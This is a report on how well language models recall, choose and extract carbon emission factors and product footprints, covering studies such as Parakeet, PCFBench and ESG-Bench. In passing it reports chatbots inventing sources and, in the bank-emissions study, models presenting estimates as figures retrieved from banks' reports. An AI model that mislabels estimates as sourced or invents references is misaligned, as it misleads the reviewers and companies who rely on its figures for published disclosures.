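No published test seems to have compared models' answers for named emission factors, such as the UK government's figure for a litre of diesel in a given year, with the official table. Systems such as *Emission-GPT* (2025) look factors up in a database, so they show how well a model can choose a factor but not what it remembers. Accuracy on citations is only an indirect guide to accuracy on factors, because a model could recall titles poorly and numbers well, or the reverse.

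In the closest thing to a direct test, *Healthcare, smartphones, and the carbon footprint* (2025), Wu, Saini and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI for the life cycle emissions of eight iPhones and five Samsung phones and compared the answers with the makers' own reports. The table gives some of the results in kilograms of CO2e. It leaves out Meta AI, which gave figures for only two phones.

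| Phone | Maker's figure | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 14 | 61 | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| iPhone 15 | 56 | 61 | 67 | 56 |
| iPhone 16 Pro | 66 | 66 | 74 | 72 |
| Galaxy S24 | 50.3 | 46 | 46 | 60 |
| Galaxy Z Flip6 | 42.8 | 42.8 | 42.8 | 69 |

ChatGPT matched the maker's figure for 9 of the 13 phones, Gemini for 8 and Claude for 5. The largest error was Claude's figure for the Galaxy Z Flip6, which was 61% too high. Some of the wrong answers are correct for a different phone. Gemini's 74 for the iPhone 16 Pro is Apple's figure for the 16 Pro Max, and ChatGPT's 61 for the iPhone 15 is the figure for the iPhone 14. The recycled-steel factor of 0.7 is also a real value attached to the wrong thing. None of the chatbots gave a figure for Google's and Amazon's smart speakers, for which the companies publish none, so they didn't always invent a number when they lacked one.

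This was an easy test, because Apple and Samsung publish these figures and many websites repeat them. The researchers also didn't control whether the chatbots searched the web. The phone results are therefore weak evidence of how chatbots handle rarer figures, such as the emission factor for one grade of steel from one country.

Angelico and Bernardini (2025) tested a related task in *Can GenAI fill banks' emissions data gap?*, asking chatbots for the 2022 emissions totals of 129 listed banks in the euro area. Claude answered from memory, while ChatGPT and Gemini could search. Claude's Scope 3 figures correlated fairly well with those of one commercial data provider (0.67 to 0.72, where 1 is a perfect correlation) and not at all with those of another. The commercial providers disagree so much that none of them can be treated as correct. ChatGPT's results changed with the number of banks in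 the request, and the correlation between two of its sets of figures was practically zero.

More worryingly, Gemini presented one set of figures as retrieved from banks' reports and websites, yet those figures correlated at 0.88 with a set that Claude had described as its own estimates. In their later summary, *Can GenAI fill the gaps in banks’ carbon emissions*, Angelico and Bernardini conclude that the models sometimes labelled probable estimates as self-reported, or the other way round. Labelling an estimate as self-reported is worse than leaving it unlabelled, because readers then have less reason to check it.

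### Why an invented source does more harm here

A reviewer can't remeasure the emissions behind a reported figure, so they have to open the cited table, find the row, and compare the value, year, region and part of the life cycle it covers. In ordinary chat, a made-up reference does little harm if the answer is right, because people often want only the answer and never open the source. Many standards for life cycle assessment require an independent reviewer to check figures against their sources, which is one reason Donaldson and colleagues tested citations.

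If the model that gave 0.7 for blast-furnace steel had given no source, a careful reviewer would ask where the number came from and would probably find the error. If the model adds the title of a plausible steel industry report that doesn't exist, the spreadsheet's source column is filled in, and the reviewer has to try to open the report to notice anything wrong. Many reviewers don't go that far. In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 76.7% of academic reviewers said they don't check references thoroughly. Auditors may be stricter, but a corporate inventory can have thousands of factors, and they usually check a sample.

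An invented source is a problem even when the number is correct. If the factor had been 2.0, the company would have the right total but still be unable to support it. The company may then copy the number and its reference into next year's spreadsheet, where the reference looks more trustworthy because it was used before.

The harm from invented sources is limited, though, because they are easier to detect than wrong emission factors. Anyone can search for a title, and a program like the one Rao and colleagues built can test thousands of links. A source that doesn't exist is also a clear reason to doubt the number beside it. Citing a real report that doesn't contain the number is more dangerous, because the citation passes any automatic check that the source exists. Donaldson's reviewers marked whether a cited document was relevant, but no test described here measured how often a real source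 contains the emission factor that a model attributes to it.

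## Emission factors chosen by a language model at Amazon

A company can keep a model from inventing emission factors by letting it choose only from an existing database. Researchers at Amazon built such a system, Parakeet, and tested it on about 11,000 purchases and materials. *Emission Factor Recommendation for Life Cycle Assessments with Generative AI* (Balaji, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Parakeet's first choice was correct 86.9% of the time. Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, uses a similar technique for some of the emissions figures it gives its customers.

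### How Parakeet picks a factor

The researchers began the project after seeing life cycle scientists spend weeks matching purchases to emission factors by hand. The purchase records are also hard to read. One item in the test data begins "FAC.WRC.OAL0508IN9.GRU - Combina o chave" and continues in Portuguese. It is a combination wrench, but a keyword search for "wrench" would miss it.

Parakeet first has a language model (Claude 3 Sonnet in the main tests) rewrite the entry in plain language. It prompts the model to act as an expert in life cycle assessment, expand abbreviations and include any details relevant to materials and manufacturing. The model described the wrench as a 9½-inch combination wrench for use in warehouses.

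A second program, an embedding model, then turns this description into a vector, here a list of 1,024 numbers. It gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. Parakeet does the same for the name of every factor in the database and ranks the factors by

*similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)*

where *a* is the vector of the description and *b* that of the factor. The result is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Parakeet keeps the ten factors with the highest scores.

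Two texts can be similar even when the products they describe have different emissions. An embedding model on its own gave the fruit "apple" a high score for the query "macbook". For the wrench, it ranked wholesalers of motor vehicle parts first and makers of saw blades and hand tools second. Parakeet therefore passes the ten candidates back to the language model, which makes the final choice and writes a justification. The language model chose the factor for hand tool makers because it covers non-powered tools such as wrenches. The factor's value comes from the database.

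Balaji and colleagues used two databases. The US government's spend-based model covers the whole economy, so every purchase belongs to some sector. Ecoinvent, a database of life cycle assessments, has gaps. For example, it has factors for pears and oranges but none for plums or grapefruit. The language model must therefore be able to answer that nothing fits. The researchers also require a factor to cover everything up to the point of sale, so "carrot production" doesn't fit carrot juice.

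The choice of database can matter more than the match between product and factor. Two existing factors for fruit growing give very different results for a pear. The American sector's factor of 0.5 kg of CO2e per dollar gives 1 kg for a $2 pear, while Ecoinvent's factor for Chinese pears, 0.31 kg per kilogram, gives about 0.06 kg for a 200 g pear.

In *Product Carbon Footprint Emission Factor Matching Algorithm Based on Large Language Models*, Wen, Pang and colleagues (2026) built a similar system and tested it on eight industrial products, including steel, cement and tyres. A language model first identifies the product, and an embedding model then searches for its emission factors.

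### How often it was right

Balaji and colleagues tested Parakeet on four sets of purchases that needed a spend-based factor and two sets of materials that needed a factor from ecoinvent. Human annotators decided which factor was correct. The table compares the fully automatic choice with a shortlist of up to ten factors that a person would pick from.

| Test data | Factors | Items | Top choice correct | Correct factor on the shortlist |
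|---|---|---|---|---|
| City of Austin invoices | Spend-based | 2,159 | 93.5% | 98.8% |
| Public collection of invoices | Spend-based | 1,121 | 97.1% | 100% |
| Office and warehouse supplies | Spend-based | 3,980 | 90.9% | 98.1% |
| Heavy equipment | Spend-based | 1,803 | 82.2% | 93.5% |
| Recipe ingredients | Ecoinvent | 1,956 | 71.0% | 72.9% |
| Grocery packaging | Ecoinvent | 195 | 82.2% | 89.2% |

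The overall 86.9% and the 93.1% for the shortlist are averages over all items, four fifths of which needed only an industry sector. The results for ingredients are worse than the 71.0% indicates, because that figure also counts ingredients that Parakeet correctly left without a factor. Only 354 of the 1,956 ingredients had a factor that met the strict rule, and Parakeet chose the right one for 98.1% of them. The right answer for the other 1,602 was "no match", but Parakeet still picked a factor for about a third of them, such as grapes for wine. By these counts, roughly 60% of the factors it assigned to ingredients were wrong. A shortlist hardly helped with ingredients, presumably because listing more factors is no use when the database has no suitable one.

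The model often didn't follow the prompt's instruction to choose only factors that covered every process. It also sometimes chose ecoinvent's "production" factors, which exclude transport to the buyer, despite an instruction to prefer the "market for" factors, which include it. This second mistake usually causes only a small error. For lentils, the "market for" factor is 0.77 kg per kilogram and the "production" factor is 0.71, a difference of 7.8%.

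When choosing spend-based factors, the model tended to match a product's subject instead of the industry that makes it. It assigned an Xbox console to the makers of software discs, although the annotators wanted the toy and game industry. It assigned a book on the neuroscience of emotion to social science research instead of book publishing.

Balaji and colleagues attribute about 5% of the apparent errors on ingredients to mistakes by the annotators. For lime peel, Parakeet correctly answered that no factor fitted, because the factor for limes didn't include peeling, but one annotator accepted that factor as a match. Three annotators judged each item and agreed 94.5% of the time on the ingredients and 97.1% on the public invoices. But they saw only Parakeet's recommendation and its shortlist, not the thousands of other factors in the database. Balaji and colleagues acknowledge that this biases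 the results. It probably also raises the agreement between annotators, since all three started from the same suggestion.

Beginners, at least, agree much less without Parakeet. One of the researchers, who was new to life cycle assessment, matched 55 items by hand in about four hours. When he rechecked some of his choices, he disagreed with 40% of them.

Watershed, a carbon accounting company, later tested its own matching system on some of Parakeet's public data. *Evaluation Criteria for AI-Assisted Product Carbon Footprinting Systems* (Ulissi, Dumit and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system chose an emission factor that experts accepted for 98.9% of 275 clearly described items. This result isn't directly comparable with Parakeet's scores, because Watershed's staff corrected the labels and allowed more than one right answer per item. More than a third of the items in Watershed's full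 test set had at least two acceptable factors.

Watershed's system did worse on its customers' own records, finding an acceptable match for 85.9% of the clearly described materials and 55.4% of the vague ones, such as "plastic part". A matching tool tested on tidy public data is therefore likely to do worse on a company's own ledgers.

### A real factor for the wrong product

Suppose a maker of window frames buys 200 tonnes of aluminium profiles from a Chinese supplier that uses newly smelted metal and coal power. The ledger entry is "ALU PROF 6063 T5", which gives the alloy but not the country or the recycled content. The table shows what happens if the model picks a different row of the database. The numbers are invented but realistic in size, and are based on a profile weight of 1.5 kg per metre.

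| Row chosen | What is wrong | Factor, kg CO2e | Reported emissions, tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profiles, new metal, China | Nothing | 18 per kg | 3,600 |
| Profiles, new metal, Europe | Country | 8 per kg | 1,600 |
| Profiles, recycled metal | Process | 2 per kg | 400 |
| Unshaped ingot, new metal, China | Life cycle boundary | 17 per kg | 3,400 |
| Profiles, new metal, China, per metre | Unit | 27 per metre, applied to kilograms | 5,400 |

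All five rows would exist in the database, so a reviewer checking for invented factors would find the chosen one there, with the right value, year and documentation. To notice the mistake, the reviewer would have to know something about the purchase that the ledger entry doesn't contain, such as where the metal came from.

The justification can make this worse. For the recycled row, a model might write that the factor covers extruded aluminium profiles and therefore fits the item's material and shape. This is true but omits the recycled content, which accounts for nearly all of the difference. Reviewers need to know where a factor might not fit, but a justification usually lists the ways it does.

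Reviewers may also compare the factor with the model's paraphrase instead of the original entry. If the paraphrase has turned "ALU PROF" into "recycled aluminium profile", a factor for recycled aluminium will match it, even though the original entry doesn't mention recycling. In the wrench example, the model added that the tool was for warehouses, which isn't in the printed entry, but this did no harm.

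Nobody seems to have measured how often a fluent justification leads a reviewer to accept a wrong factor, but the pace of review gives some reason for concern. Balaji and colleagues report that Parakeet assigns 8,000 factors a day on its own and 2,000 a day with six people reviewing. That is about 330 items per reviewer, or less than a minute and a half for each in an eight-hour day. A reviewer has time to check whether a justification sounds reasonable, but not to ask the supplier about its furnace.

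Parakeet's main precision figure also doesn't cover all these mismatches, because the researchers treat choosing a factor for the right region as an extension and report it separately. The figure gives every item equal weight regardless of tonnes, so a wrong factor for a box of gloves lowers it as much as a wrong factor for the aluminium in this example.

### How AWS estimates the emissions of its servers

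AWS rents computing power and storage to other companies, which count the resulting emissions in their own Scope 3. It gives each customer an estimate of these emissions, which the customer's sustainability staff can now open directly in an online console, according to Trellis' *Amazon opens up its cloud emissions data*. An error in the estimation method can therefore end up in many companies' disclosures.

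The estimate includes embodied emissions, which come from making the servers and buildings rather than running them. Amazon's *AWS Customer Carbon Footprint Methodology* (2025) describes four ways of calculating them for a server part. For the parts that matter most, AWS does a life cycle assessment based on their materials and manufacturing steps. If it lacks the data, it extrapolates from similar parts, for example by estimating a hard drive's emissions from its capacity. For minor parts, such as cable connectors, it multiplies an estimated mass by the average emission factor for the category. As a last resort, it estimates emissions from the part's cost.

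AWS uses the language model to choose emission factors that are category averages. In a blog post of December 2025, it explained that the model picks a factor from the part's description using retrieval and k-nearest neighbours, a method that finds the labelled examples most similar to a new part and gives the part the label that most of them share. In its methodology, published two months earlier, AWS had described this route as nearest-neighbour classification without mentioning a language model. AWS doesn't name Parakeet in either account, and Balaji and colleagues state that their methods are not indicative of how Amazon calculates its footprint.

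AWS checks the matches with automatic rules, one of which requires the factor's unit to suit the category of part. That rule would reject the per-metre factor in the aluminium example, but it would accept factors for the wrong country, process or life cycle boundary, because those are all per kilogram.

AWS also gives every part a quality score. The score depends on the calculation method, so a connector with the wrong factor can apparently score as high as one with the right factor. An algorithm uses the scores to choose between the figure for a whole assembly and the sum of the figures for its parts. AWS also tracks the share of emissions it calculates from physical data instead of spending, and category averages count towards that share even when a part is matched to the wrong factor.

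The damage is probably limited, because AWS uses the language model for small parts and does detailed assessments only for the important ones. AWS's post doesn't give an error rate for the matches or the share of emissions that depends on them.

A language model also matches descriptions of AWS's spending on data centre construction to American industry codes. AWS then uses the US government's model to make spend-based estimates, which fill gaps in its life cycle data. Parakeet did best at this kind of task, but a correct code doesn't guarantee a correct factor. The government's model treats every supplier as American, as Davis and colleagues showed, and AWS's adjustments for exchange rates and prices don't account for differences between American and Chinese emission factors.

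The outside reviewer, the environmental and safety services firm Apex, gave limited assurance on the methodology and on selected Scope 3 data in its *Independent Validation Opinion Declaration* of 3 October 2025. Apex reviewed the data collection, assumptions and information systems, and interviewed the staff who developed the model. It set a 5% threshold for the combined errors in the data it sampled, and concluded that nothing had come to its attention to suggest that the method was unfair in any material respect.

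AWS tells customers that a third party has independently verified the methodology document. That is accurate, but the verifier, Apex, lists no test of the language model's matches. Apex's letter also predates the post in which AWS described the model's role in choosing emission factors for connectors, so customers can't tell whether Apex examined that step.

### Whether retrieval is worth using

The case for retrieval is strong for a long list of minor purchases. A program can reject any factor that isn't in the database, including those the model invents. Parakeet took 11 seconds and cost about one cent for each spend-based match. The beginner disagreed with himself 40% of the time, which suggests that manual matching is not very reliable. Balaji and colleagues still recommend human review for critical decisions and for items with a large environmental impact.

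Mismatches still occur, and the two companies disagree about what a system should do when no emission factor fits. Amazon's Parakeet is supposed to decline to choose one. Watershed's system always chooses the nearest factor and marks poor matches for review, because Watershed considers an approximate factor better than a gap. *Quality-Aware Automation for LCI Database Mapping* (2026), which describes Watershed's system, reports that earlier systems gave no answer for 70–73% of items. A system that declines this often leaves most of the work to people, but an approximate factor is better than a gap only if it stays marked as a poor match wherever it is used.

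To find poor matches, Watershed has a second language model score every match without seeing the first model's reasoning, so that a persuasive justification can't influence the score. Ulissi and colleagues compared this with having a model score its own matches. Among the highest-scoring matches, 2.1% were wrong when the model scored its own and 0.3% were wrong when a separate model scored them.

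In a test on 1,039 items, experts would have accepted 90.7% of the system's matches. A person who reviewed the 20% of items with the worst scores would have caught 67% of the errors, and 74% of the errors that put emissions off by more than 100%. If the reviewer corrected every error among those items, about 3% of all items would still have a wrong factor. Watershed sells the system, and its own staff decided which matches were acceptable.

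## Product footprints with plausible totals and wrong steps

A database often has no factor for a finished product, so someone has to build the product's footprint from its parts. An analyst lists the components, finds out how much material and energy goes into each, matches every input to an emission factor and adds up the results:

*product footprint = Σ (amount of input × emission factor of input) + direct emissions from production*

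Calculating a product's carbon footprint can take days or months. In a PwC survey cited in Trellis' *Why AI carbon footprinting tools are prone to misleading results*, 69% of companies had footprints for less than a quarter of their products.

Several firms now sell AI tools that produce a complete product footprint from a list of materials or a short description. Makersite promises assessments of a company's entire product range in seconds. Watershed advertises its tool for comparing materials, marketing lower-carbon goods and feeding product figures into the corporate footprint. That last use means a mistake in one product's footprint can reach the company's published Scope 3 figure.

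### From a product's name to its footprint

*AutoPCF* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023), by a team mostly from Alibaba Cloud, was an early attempt to automate every step of a product footprint. Given a product's name, a language model listed the production processes, then the materials, energy and waste of each process, then the amounts. An embedding model matched each input to a factor in ecoinvent, much as Parakeet does, and the program multiplied the amounts by the factors and summed the results. The researchers ran five language models 20 times each on three products that their own experts had already assessed.

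GPT-3.5 was the most accurate of the five models. Its median estimate for hot-rolled steel was 2.1 kg of CO2e per kilogram, compared with 2.3 from the experts. It was off by 35% for dyed fabric and by 85% for a lithium battery. The other four models, using the same method, had average errors between 57% and 344%.

GPT-3.5's lists of production processes were much less accurate than the steel result suggests. Across the three products, it found 72% of the processes on the experts' lists, but only 52% of the processes it named were on those lists. Some mismatches may be harmless, since two analysts can divide the same steelworks into different processes. Still, a total within 10% of the experts' figure did not prove that the model had described how the product is made.

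### What PCFBench tests

In August 2026, Krishna Rao and other Watershed researchers published *PCFBench*, which examines this problem in current models. They tested eight leading models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI on 614 expert-labelled items divided into six tasks.

The six tasks require four skills, illustrated here with an invented desk lamp. Decomposition means breaking the lamp into a base, an arm, a light and a cable, and these into materials, even if the only description is "LED desk lamp, black". Retrieval means finding data, such as the electricity needed to shape a kilogram of aluminium, when sources may conflict. Ontology matching means assigning each input to the right category in a fixed system, as Parakeet does with emission factors. Numerical extraction means taking the right number and unit from a text. A specification sheet may give the lamp's weight with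 and without packaging, and only one of these weights belongs in the calculation.

Earlier tests scored either the total alone, which hides where the errors are, or single steps, which misses how a mistake in one step affects the next. PCFBench scores the tasks separately and also has the models generate whole footprints.

When asked for a product's total emissions, the strongest models came within a factor of two of the declared figure for 77% of products. According to Trellis, the test covered 175 products from sectors including materials, chemicals and textiles, so about 40 totals fell outside even this wide range. The rate dropped to 37–58% when the models generated the footprint step by step, and only 45–75% of the results obeyed conservation of mass. No model was best at everything, so a company can't solve the problem by picking the right one.

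Models probably give plausible totals but wrong steps partly because they can guess a total from typical figures for similar products. To build the footprint, a model has to get many separate numbers right, and errors in a part's weight and emission factor multiply. If a model overstates the weight of an aluminium frame by 50% and uses an emission factor that is 50% too high, both inputs are within a factor of two of the correct values, but the frame's emissions come out at 2.25 times the correct figure.

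Companies therefore have to choose between a bare total, which is more often roughly right, and a breakdown, which a reviewer can check. A bare total has no audit trail, so the reviewer can only compare it with other totals.

### How errors cancel

Errors in different parts of a product footprint can offset each other. Suppose making a desk emits 100 kg of CO2e, with 60 kg from the steel frame and 40 kg from the wooden top. A model estimates 30 kg for the frame and 70 kg for the top. The total is right, so a test that scores only totals would miss both errors.

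The company then decides to halve the emissions of the part that seems to matter most, the top.

| | Frame, kg CO2e | Top, kg CO2e | Total, kg CO2e |
|---|---|---|---|
| True emissions | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Model's estimate | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| After the redesign, according to the model | 30 | 35 | 65 |
| After the redesign, in fact | 60 | 20 | 80 |

Halving the top's emissions saves 20 kg, 10 kg less than halving the frame's would have saved. The company may also advertise a 35% cut when the real one is 20%. Because its original total was correct, checking that figure would have given no reason to doubt the claim.

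The same problem affects purchasing. Trellis gives the example of an electronics maker that seeks a new supplier for one component to reduce its emissions. If the emissions figure for that component is wrong, the search may be a waste of time.

### Footprints that break the law of conservation of mass

Whatever goes into a process has to come out as product, by-product, waste or gas. A footprint that breaks this rule is wrong even if nobody knows the product's true emissions.

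Suppose an office chair weighs 10 kg, and a model lists 4 kg of steel, 2 kg of plastic and 1 kg of foam, leaving 3 kg unaccounted for. With illustrative factors of 2.5, 3 and 5 kg of CO2e per kilogram, the listed materials add up to 21 kg of CO2e. If the missing material is aluminium, at 18 kg of CO2e per kilogram, the correct figure is 75 kg. A model may also list 14 kg of material for a 10 kg chair and no waste, in which case it has either counted something twice or left out 4 kg of scrap.

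Some mass-balance errors show up only in a check of individual elements. If a model lists 1.1 kg of ore as the input for 1 kg of iron, more mass goes in than comes out, but the ore can't contain enough iron. Even pure magnetite, the richest common iron ore, is only about 72% iron, so 1 kg of iron needs at least 1.38 kg of ore.

A short program can do these checks. Ulissi and colleagues report that Watershed's own footprinting tool checks mass balance and unit conversions with ordinary code instead of a language model, so the answer is the same every time. The code can detect that the chair's listed parts weigh too little, but it can't identify what is missing. If the model then scales up the parts it has already listed until they weigh 10 kg, the chair passes the check with a footprint of 30 kg, which is still less than half the real figure.

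### How loose a factor of two is

An estimate is within a factor of two if it falls between half and double the reference value. If a purchase caused 1,000 tonnes of emissions, any estimate from 500 to 2,000 tonnes counts as a success, so two tools can both succeed with estimates that differ by a factor of four.

The 77% success rate is also a poor guide to how close the successful estimates were. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, that rate implies that about half of all estimates are at least 48% too high or 32% too low. Apex, the firm that reviewed AWS's method, allowed combined errors of 5% in the data it sampled. A company that aims to cut emissions by 5% a year couldn't track its progress with estimates this rough.

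Errors in individual product estimates only partly cancel when the products are added up. If two products emit 100 kg each and a tool estimates 50 kg for one and 200 kg for the other, both estimates are off by a factor of two, but the total is 250 kg instead of 200 kg.

Ulissi, Rao and colleagues explain that Watershed uses this threshold because declared footprints of identical products can differ by more than 50% even when all of them comply with the rules. Six expert teams who modelled cotton growing from the same input data got climate results that varied by 44%, even without emissions from land use change. Since declared footprints are themselves estimates, a factor of two is a reasonable standard for screening thousands of purchases to find the few that deserve a proper study, but a figure with that much uncertainty isn't fit to publish as a single number.

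Watershed sells a tool that checks the steps, so it has a commercial interest in a finding that general-purpose models get them wrong. But the researchers released the data and test program, so competitors can repeat the test, and Trellis reports that the team also intended the benchmark for specialist tools, including Watershed's.

Watershed's earlier test of its own tool gave similar results. Ulissi and colleagues compared the tool's output with 269 declared footprints and found a median error of 33%, with estimates too high about as often as too low. One in ten was at least 98% too high and one in ten at least 49% too low, so about 80% fell within a factor of two. That is only slightly better than the 77% in PCFBench, although the products differ.

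To check the steps, Watershed had a second AI agent search for published reference values, and a person checked a sample of those values. With this method, 90% of the totals passed, compared with about 80% when they were checked against declared footprints, which suggests that the agent's references were a looser test. Only 75% of the key input rates, such as the electricity used per kilogram of product, were realistic. The researchers think this is partly because good reference values are hard to find, since input rates vary between factories. They also say that the tool's first footprints, in August 2024, "appeared plausible but had a high error rate" once they evaluated them systematically.

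### Better results for electronics

Some specialised systems come much closer than a factor of two. *Towards Autonomous Sustainability Assessment via Multimodal AI Agents* (Zhang and Iyer, 2025) describes a system that starts from the name or a photo of an electronic device. One AI agent acts as the life cycle expert and decides which kinds of component the component list must cover. The other stands in for the engineers and suppliers an expert would question, and searches for specifications, photos from repair websites and filings with the US communications regulator. An image program then finds the circuit board and identifies and measures the chips, and the system multiplies the resulting list by emission factors from a database.

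The product footprint estimates were within 19% of expert assessments and took less than a minute each. For iPhones, the estimates differed from Apple's own reports by 18% on average. For a graphics card and a motherboard, product types the researchers hadn't used during development, the totals were within 20% of the reported values.

Electronics is a favourable case because hobbyists take popular devices apart and publish the photos, which nobody does for an industrial solvent or a steel bracket. But unlike the models in PCFBench, the system also measures real components where it can, so its list of a phone's parts does not depend entirely on what a language model generates. This approach might carry over to other products.

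Zhang and Iyer also tried skipping the steps and estimating a new product's footprint as a weighted average of the published footprints of the five most similar products. The error for Asus computers and displays was 12%, lower than the detailed method's error on iPhones. But the examples also came from Asus, and the researchers note that reported footprints vary considerably between companies because of different assumptions. The estimates may therefore reflect Asus's accounting assumptions as well as its products' emissions. For Dell products the error was 17%, after an adjustment for the difference between the companies. A designer also can't use the average to work out which part to change.

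The researchers suggest that even estimates too rough for carbon accounting could identify the parts of a product that cause the most emissions. PCFBench gives a reason to doubt this for general-purpose models, because identifying those parts requires correct steps, and the models' totals were better than their steps.

### Rankings hold up better than amounts

Some uses only require knowing which of two products has the higher footprint. For *Eco-Amazon*, Spillo, De Filippo and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash estimate the lifetime emissions of 159 consumer products with declared footprints. They prompted the models to use an official figure if they could find one and to estimate otherwise. The table shows some of the results.

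| Product | Declared, kg CO2e | o3-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levi's 501 jeans | 33.4 | 33.4 | 33.0 |
| Long-sleeved T-shirt | 4.5 | 6.6 | 6.1 |
| T-shirt | 5.7 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| Coffee table | 17.1 | 69.8 | 25.5 |
| ThinkPad P1 laptop | 312 | 347.5 | 639.3 |
| Dell U2717D monitor | 541 | 232.5 | 239.3 |
| Toilet paper | 2,040 | 1,075 | 3,861 |

Both models estimated the monitor's footprint at less than half the declared figure. Their estimates for the toilet paper were within a factor of two of the declared figure, which is presumably for about a tonne of paper, but one was 965 kg too low and the other 1,821 kg too high.

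The models did much better at ranking the products. Spillo and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, rescaled so that a random order scores 0.5. On the usual scale, where a random order scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1, o3-mini reached 0.93 for electronics, 0.84 for home and kitchen products and only 0.51 for clothing. The high scores partly reflect easy comparisons, such as a laptop with a computer mouse. Similar products are harder to rank. Both models ranked the long-sleeved T-shirt above the other T-shirt, presumably because it has more fabric, but its declared footprint is lower.

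o3-mini's estimate for the jeans matches the published figure to the first decimal place, which suggests that the model had learned that figure. Spillo and colleagues don't mind, because a remembered figure is still correct, but a company doesn't need an estimate for a product that already has a published footprint. The researchers went on to estimate footprints for 49,902 Amazon products, most of which have no official figure. The models may have learned other published figures too, so their results on the 159 test products may overstate how well they did on the Amazon products.

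Online shops could use such estimates to recommend lower-carbon products, but a correct ranking may not be enough. The recommendation system described in *Trading Engagement for Sustainability* (2026) also needs reasonably accurate amounts. Its designers tested three methods on 771 products with company-reported footprints, hiding each product's own figure and supplying those of its five closest neighbours. They chose a language model that received examples because it had the lowest absolute error. Accurate amounts matter even more in a company's emissions disclosure, which adds them up. If a model estimated every product's footprint at half its true value, the ranking would be correct but the reported total would be half of what it should be.

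## Errors in reading figures out of sustainability reports

If a supplier has published its emissions, a language model only has to find the right figure in the supplier's report and copy it, rather than estimate it. It can also copy figures from the company's own documents, such as electricity bills and last year's emissions inventory. But a misread figure goes into the company's disclosure with a real document as its source, so reviewers have little reason to doubt it.

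Most tests of how well language models read figures out of sustainability reports come from researchers who collect companies' published figures, which is the same task on a larger scale. According to LMU Munich's *Sustainability reports* (2026), one team used AI to analyse 2.9 million indicators from ten years of annual reports.

### Typical misreadings

Suppose a carmaker buys 5% of a steelmaker's output. The carmaker has no emissions figure for the steel itself, so it counts 5% of the steelmaker's Scope 1 and 2 emissions in its own Scope 3. The steelmaker's report contains this table, which is invented for the example.

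| Thousand tonnes of CO2e | 2019 (base year) | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope 1 | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| of which European plants | 1,100 | 900 |
| Scope 2, location-based | 500 | 400 |
| Scope 2, market-based | 450 | 100 |

The two Scope 2 figures cover the same electricity. The location-based one uses the average emissions of the local grid, and the market-based one uses the emissions of the suppliers the company has contracts with. Companies following the GHG Protocol should publish both if they have the data.

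The carmaker's share for 2025 is 5% of 1.6 million tonnes, or 80,000 tonnes, using the market-based figure. If the model takes Scope 1 from the base-year column, the share becomes 105,000 tonnes. If it takes the subtotal for European plants, the share becomes 50,000 tonnes. If it misses the heading and reads thousands of tonnes as tonnes, the share becomes 80 tonnes.

The location-based figure gives 95,000 tonnes, which is a legitimate answer. But if the carmaker used the market-based figure last year, its emissions from this steel will seem to have risen by 19% even if nothing changed.

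Market-based Scope 2 emissions can also be higher than location-based ones. For 2024, the energy company Enel reported 4.9 million tonnes of market-based Scope 2 emissions and 3.1 million tonnes of location-based ones. Both figures are in the dataset of *Scope3Trace*, whose documentation describes market-based values as typically no higher than location-based ones. A plausibility check based on that rule would flag Enel's correct figures.

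Sometimes the report doesn't contain enough information to choose the right figure. The investment data company MSCI estimates that around 40% of reported Scope 1 and 2 emissions don't specify their scope or which operations they cover (*The Promise and Limitations of AI in Climate Data*, 2026).

### Adding and omitting

In *ESG-Bench*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, 270 questions about 94 corporate reports. The questions covered environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters, so only some concerned emissions. The model had to give an answer, the page it came from, and whether the information was in text, a table or a graphic. Two PhD-level students in economics, sustainability or related fields checked each answer, and a third settled disagreements.

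The examples in this table are invented. They show what each result would mean for a question about the steelmaker's Scope 1 and 2 emissions in 2025.

| Result | Share of answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 46.7% | Gives Scope 1 and both Scope 2 figures |
| Incomplete | 34.8% | Gives Scope 1 only |
| Hallucinated | 15.6% | Gives a figure that the report doesn't contain |
| Answer not found | 3.0% | "Not provided" |

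The paper also gives a figure of 84.4%, which is easy to mistake for the model's accuracy but includes the answers that the annotators had to correct or complete.

Sun and colleagues distinguish additive hallucinations, in which the model gives unsupported information, from omissive ones, in which it fails to answer although the report contains the answer. Only the last row of the table counts as omissive, but incomplete answers also leave out information. Incomplete answers and failures to answer together make up 37.8% of all responses, more than twice the share of hallucinated answers.

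Omitted figures are harder to find than added ones. A reviewer can check an added figure by opening the cited page, but if the model's output lists a supplier's figure as unpublished, the reviewer would have to search the whole report to check. If the reviewer misses the omission, the company may use an industry average even though the supplier's own figure was available.

The error rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers varied the wording of the questions to make hallucinations more likely. They also asked GPT-4o whether each of its answers could be found in the source, and its judgement agreed with the annotators' 80.4% of the time. Sun and colleagues consider this good enough to help train other models, but a company that used the model to check its own work would get a wrong result about one time in five.

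### Training models to work in steps

Sun and colleagues then tried to reduce the errors by fine-tuning three small open models, or training them further on examples of the task. Each example included a report passage and a question. In one version, the models learned only to give the right answer or "Not provided". In another, they learned to identify the topic of the question, find the relevant sentences, decide whether these answer the question, and then answer. The table shows the share of 300 test questions that each model got right.

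| Model | No further training | Trained on answers | Trained on four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 76.0% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Gemma 2 (2 billion) | 71.0% | 63.3% | 92.0% |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 80.7% | 80.0% | 90.0% |

Llama's errors fell from 72 to 12. It improved from 67.6% to 92.5% on questions that the passage answered, and from 83.5% to 99.4% on questions that the passage didn't answer. Training on answers alone made Gemma worse, mainly because it more often missed answers that were in the passage.

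These results don't show that GPT-4o would improve as much, because the researchers didn't fine-tune it. The small models also had an easier task than searching a whole report, because they received a passage averaging about 2,600 tokens, or roughly 2,000 words.

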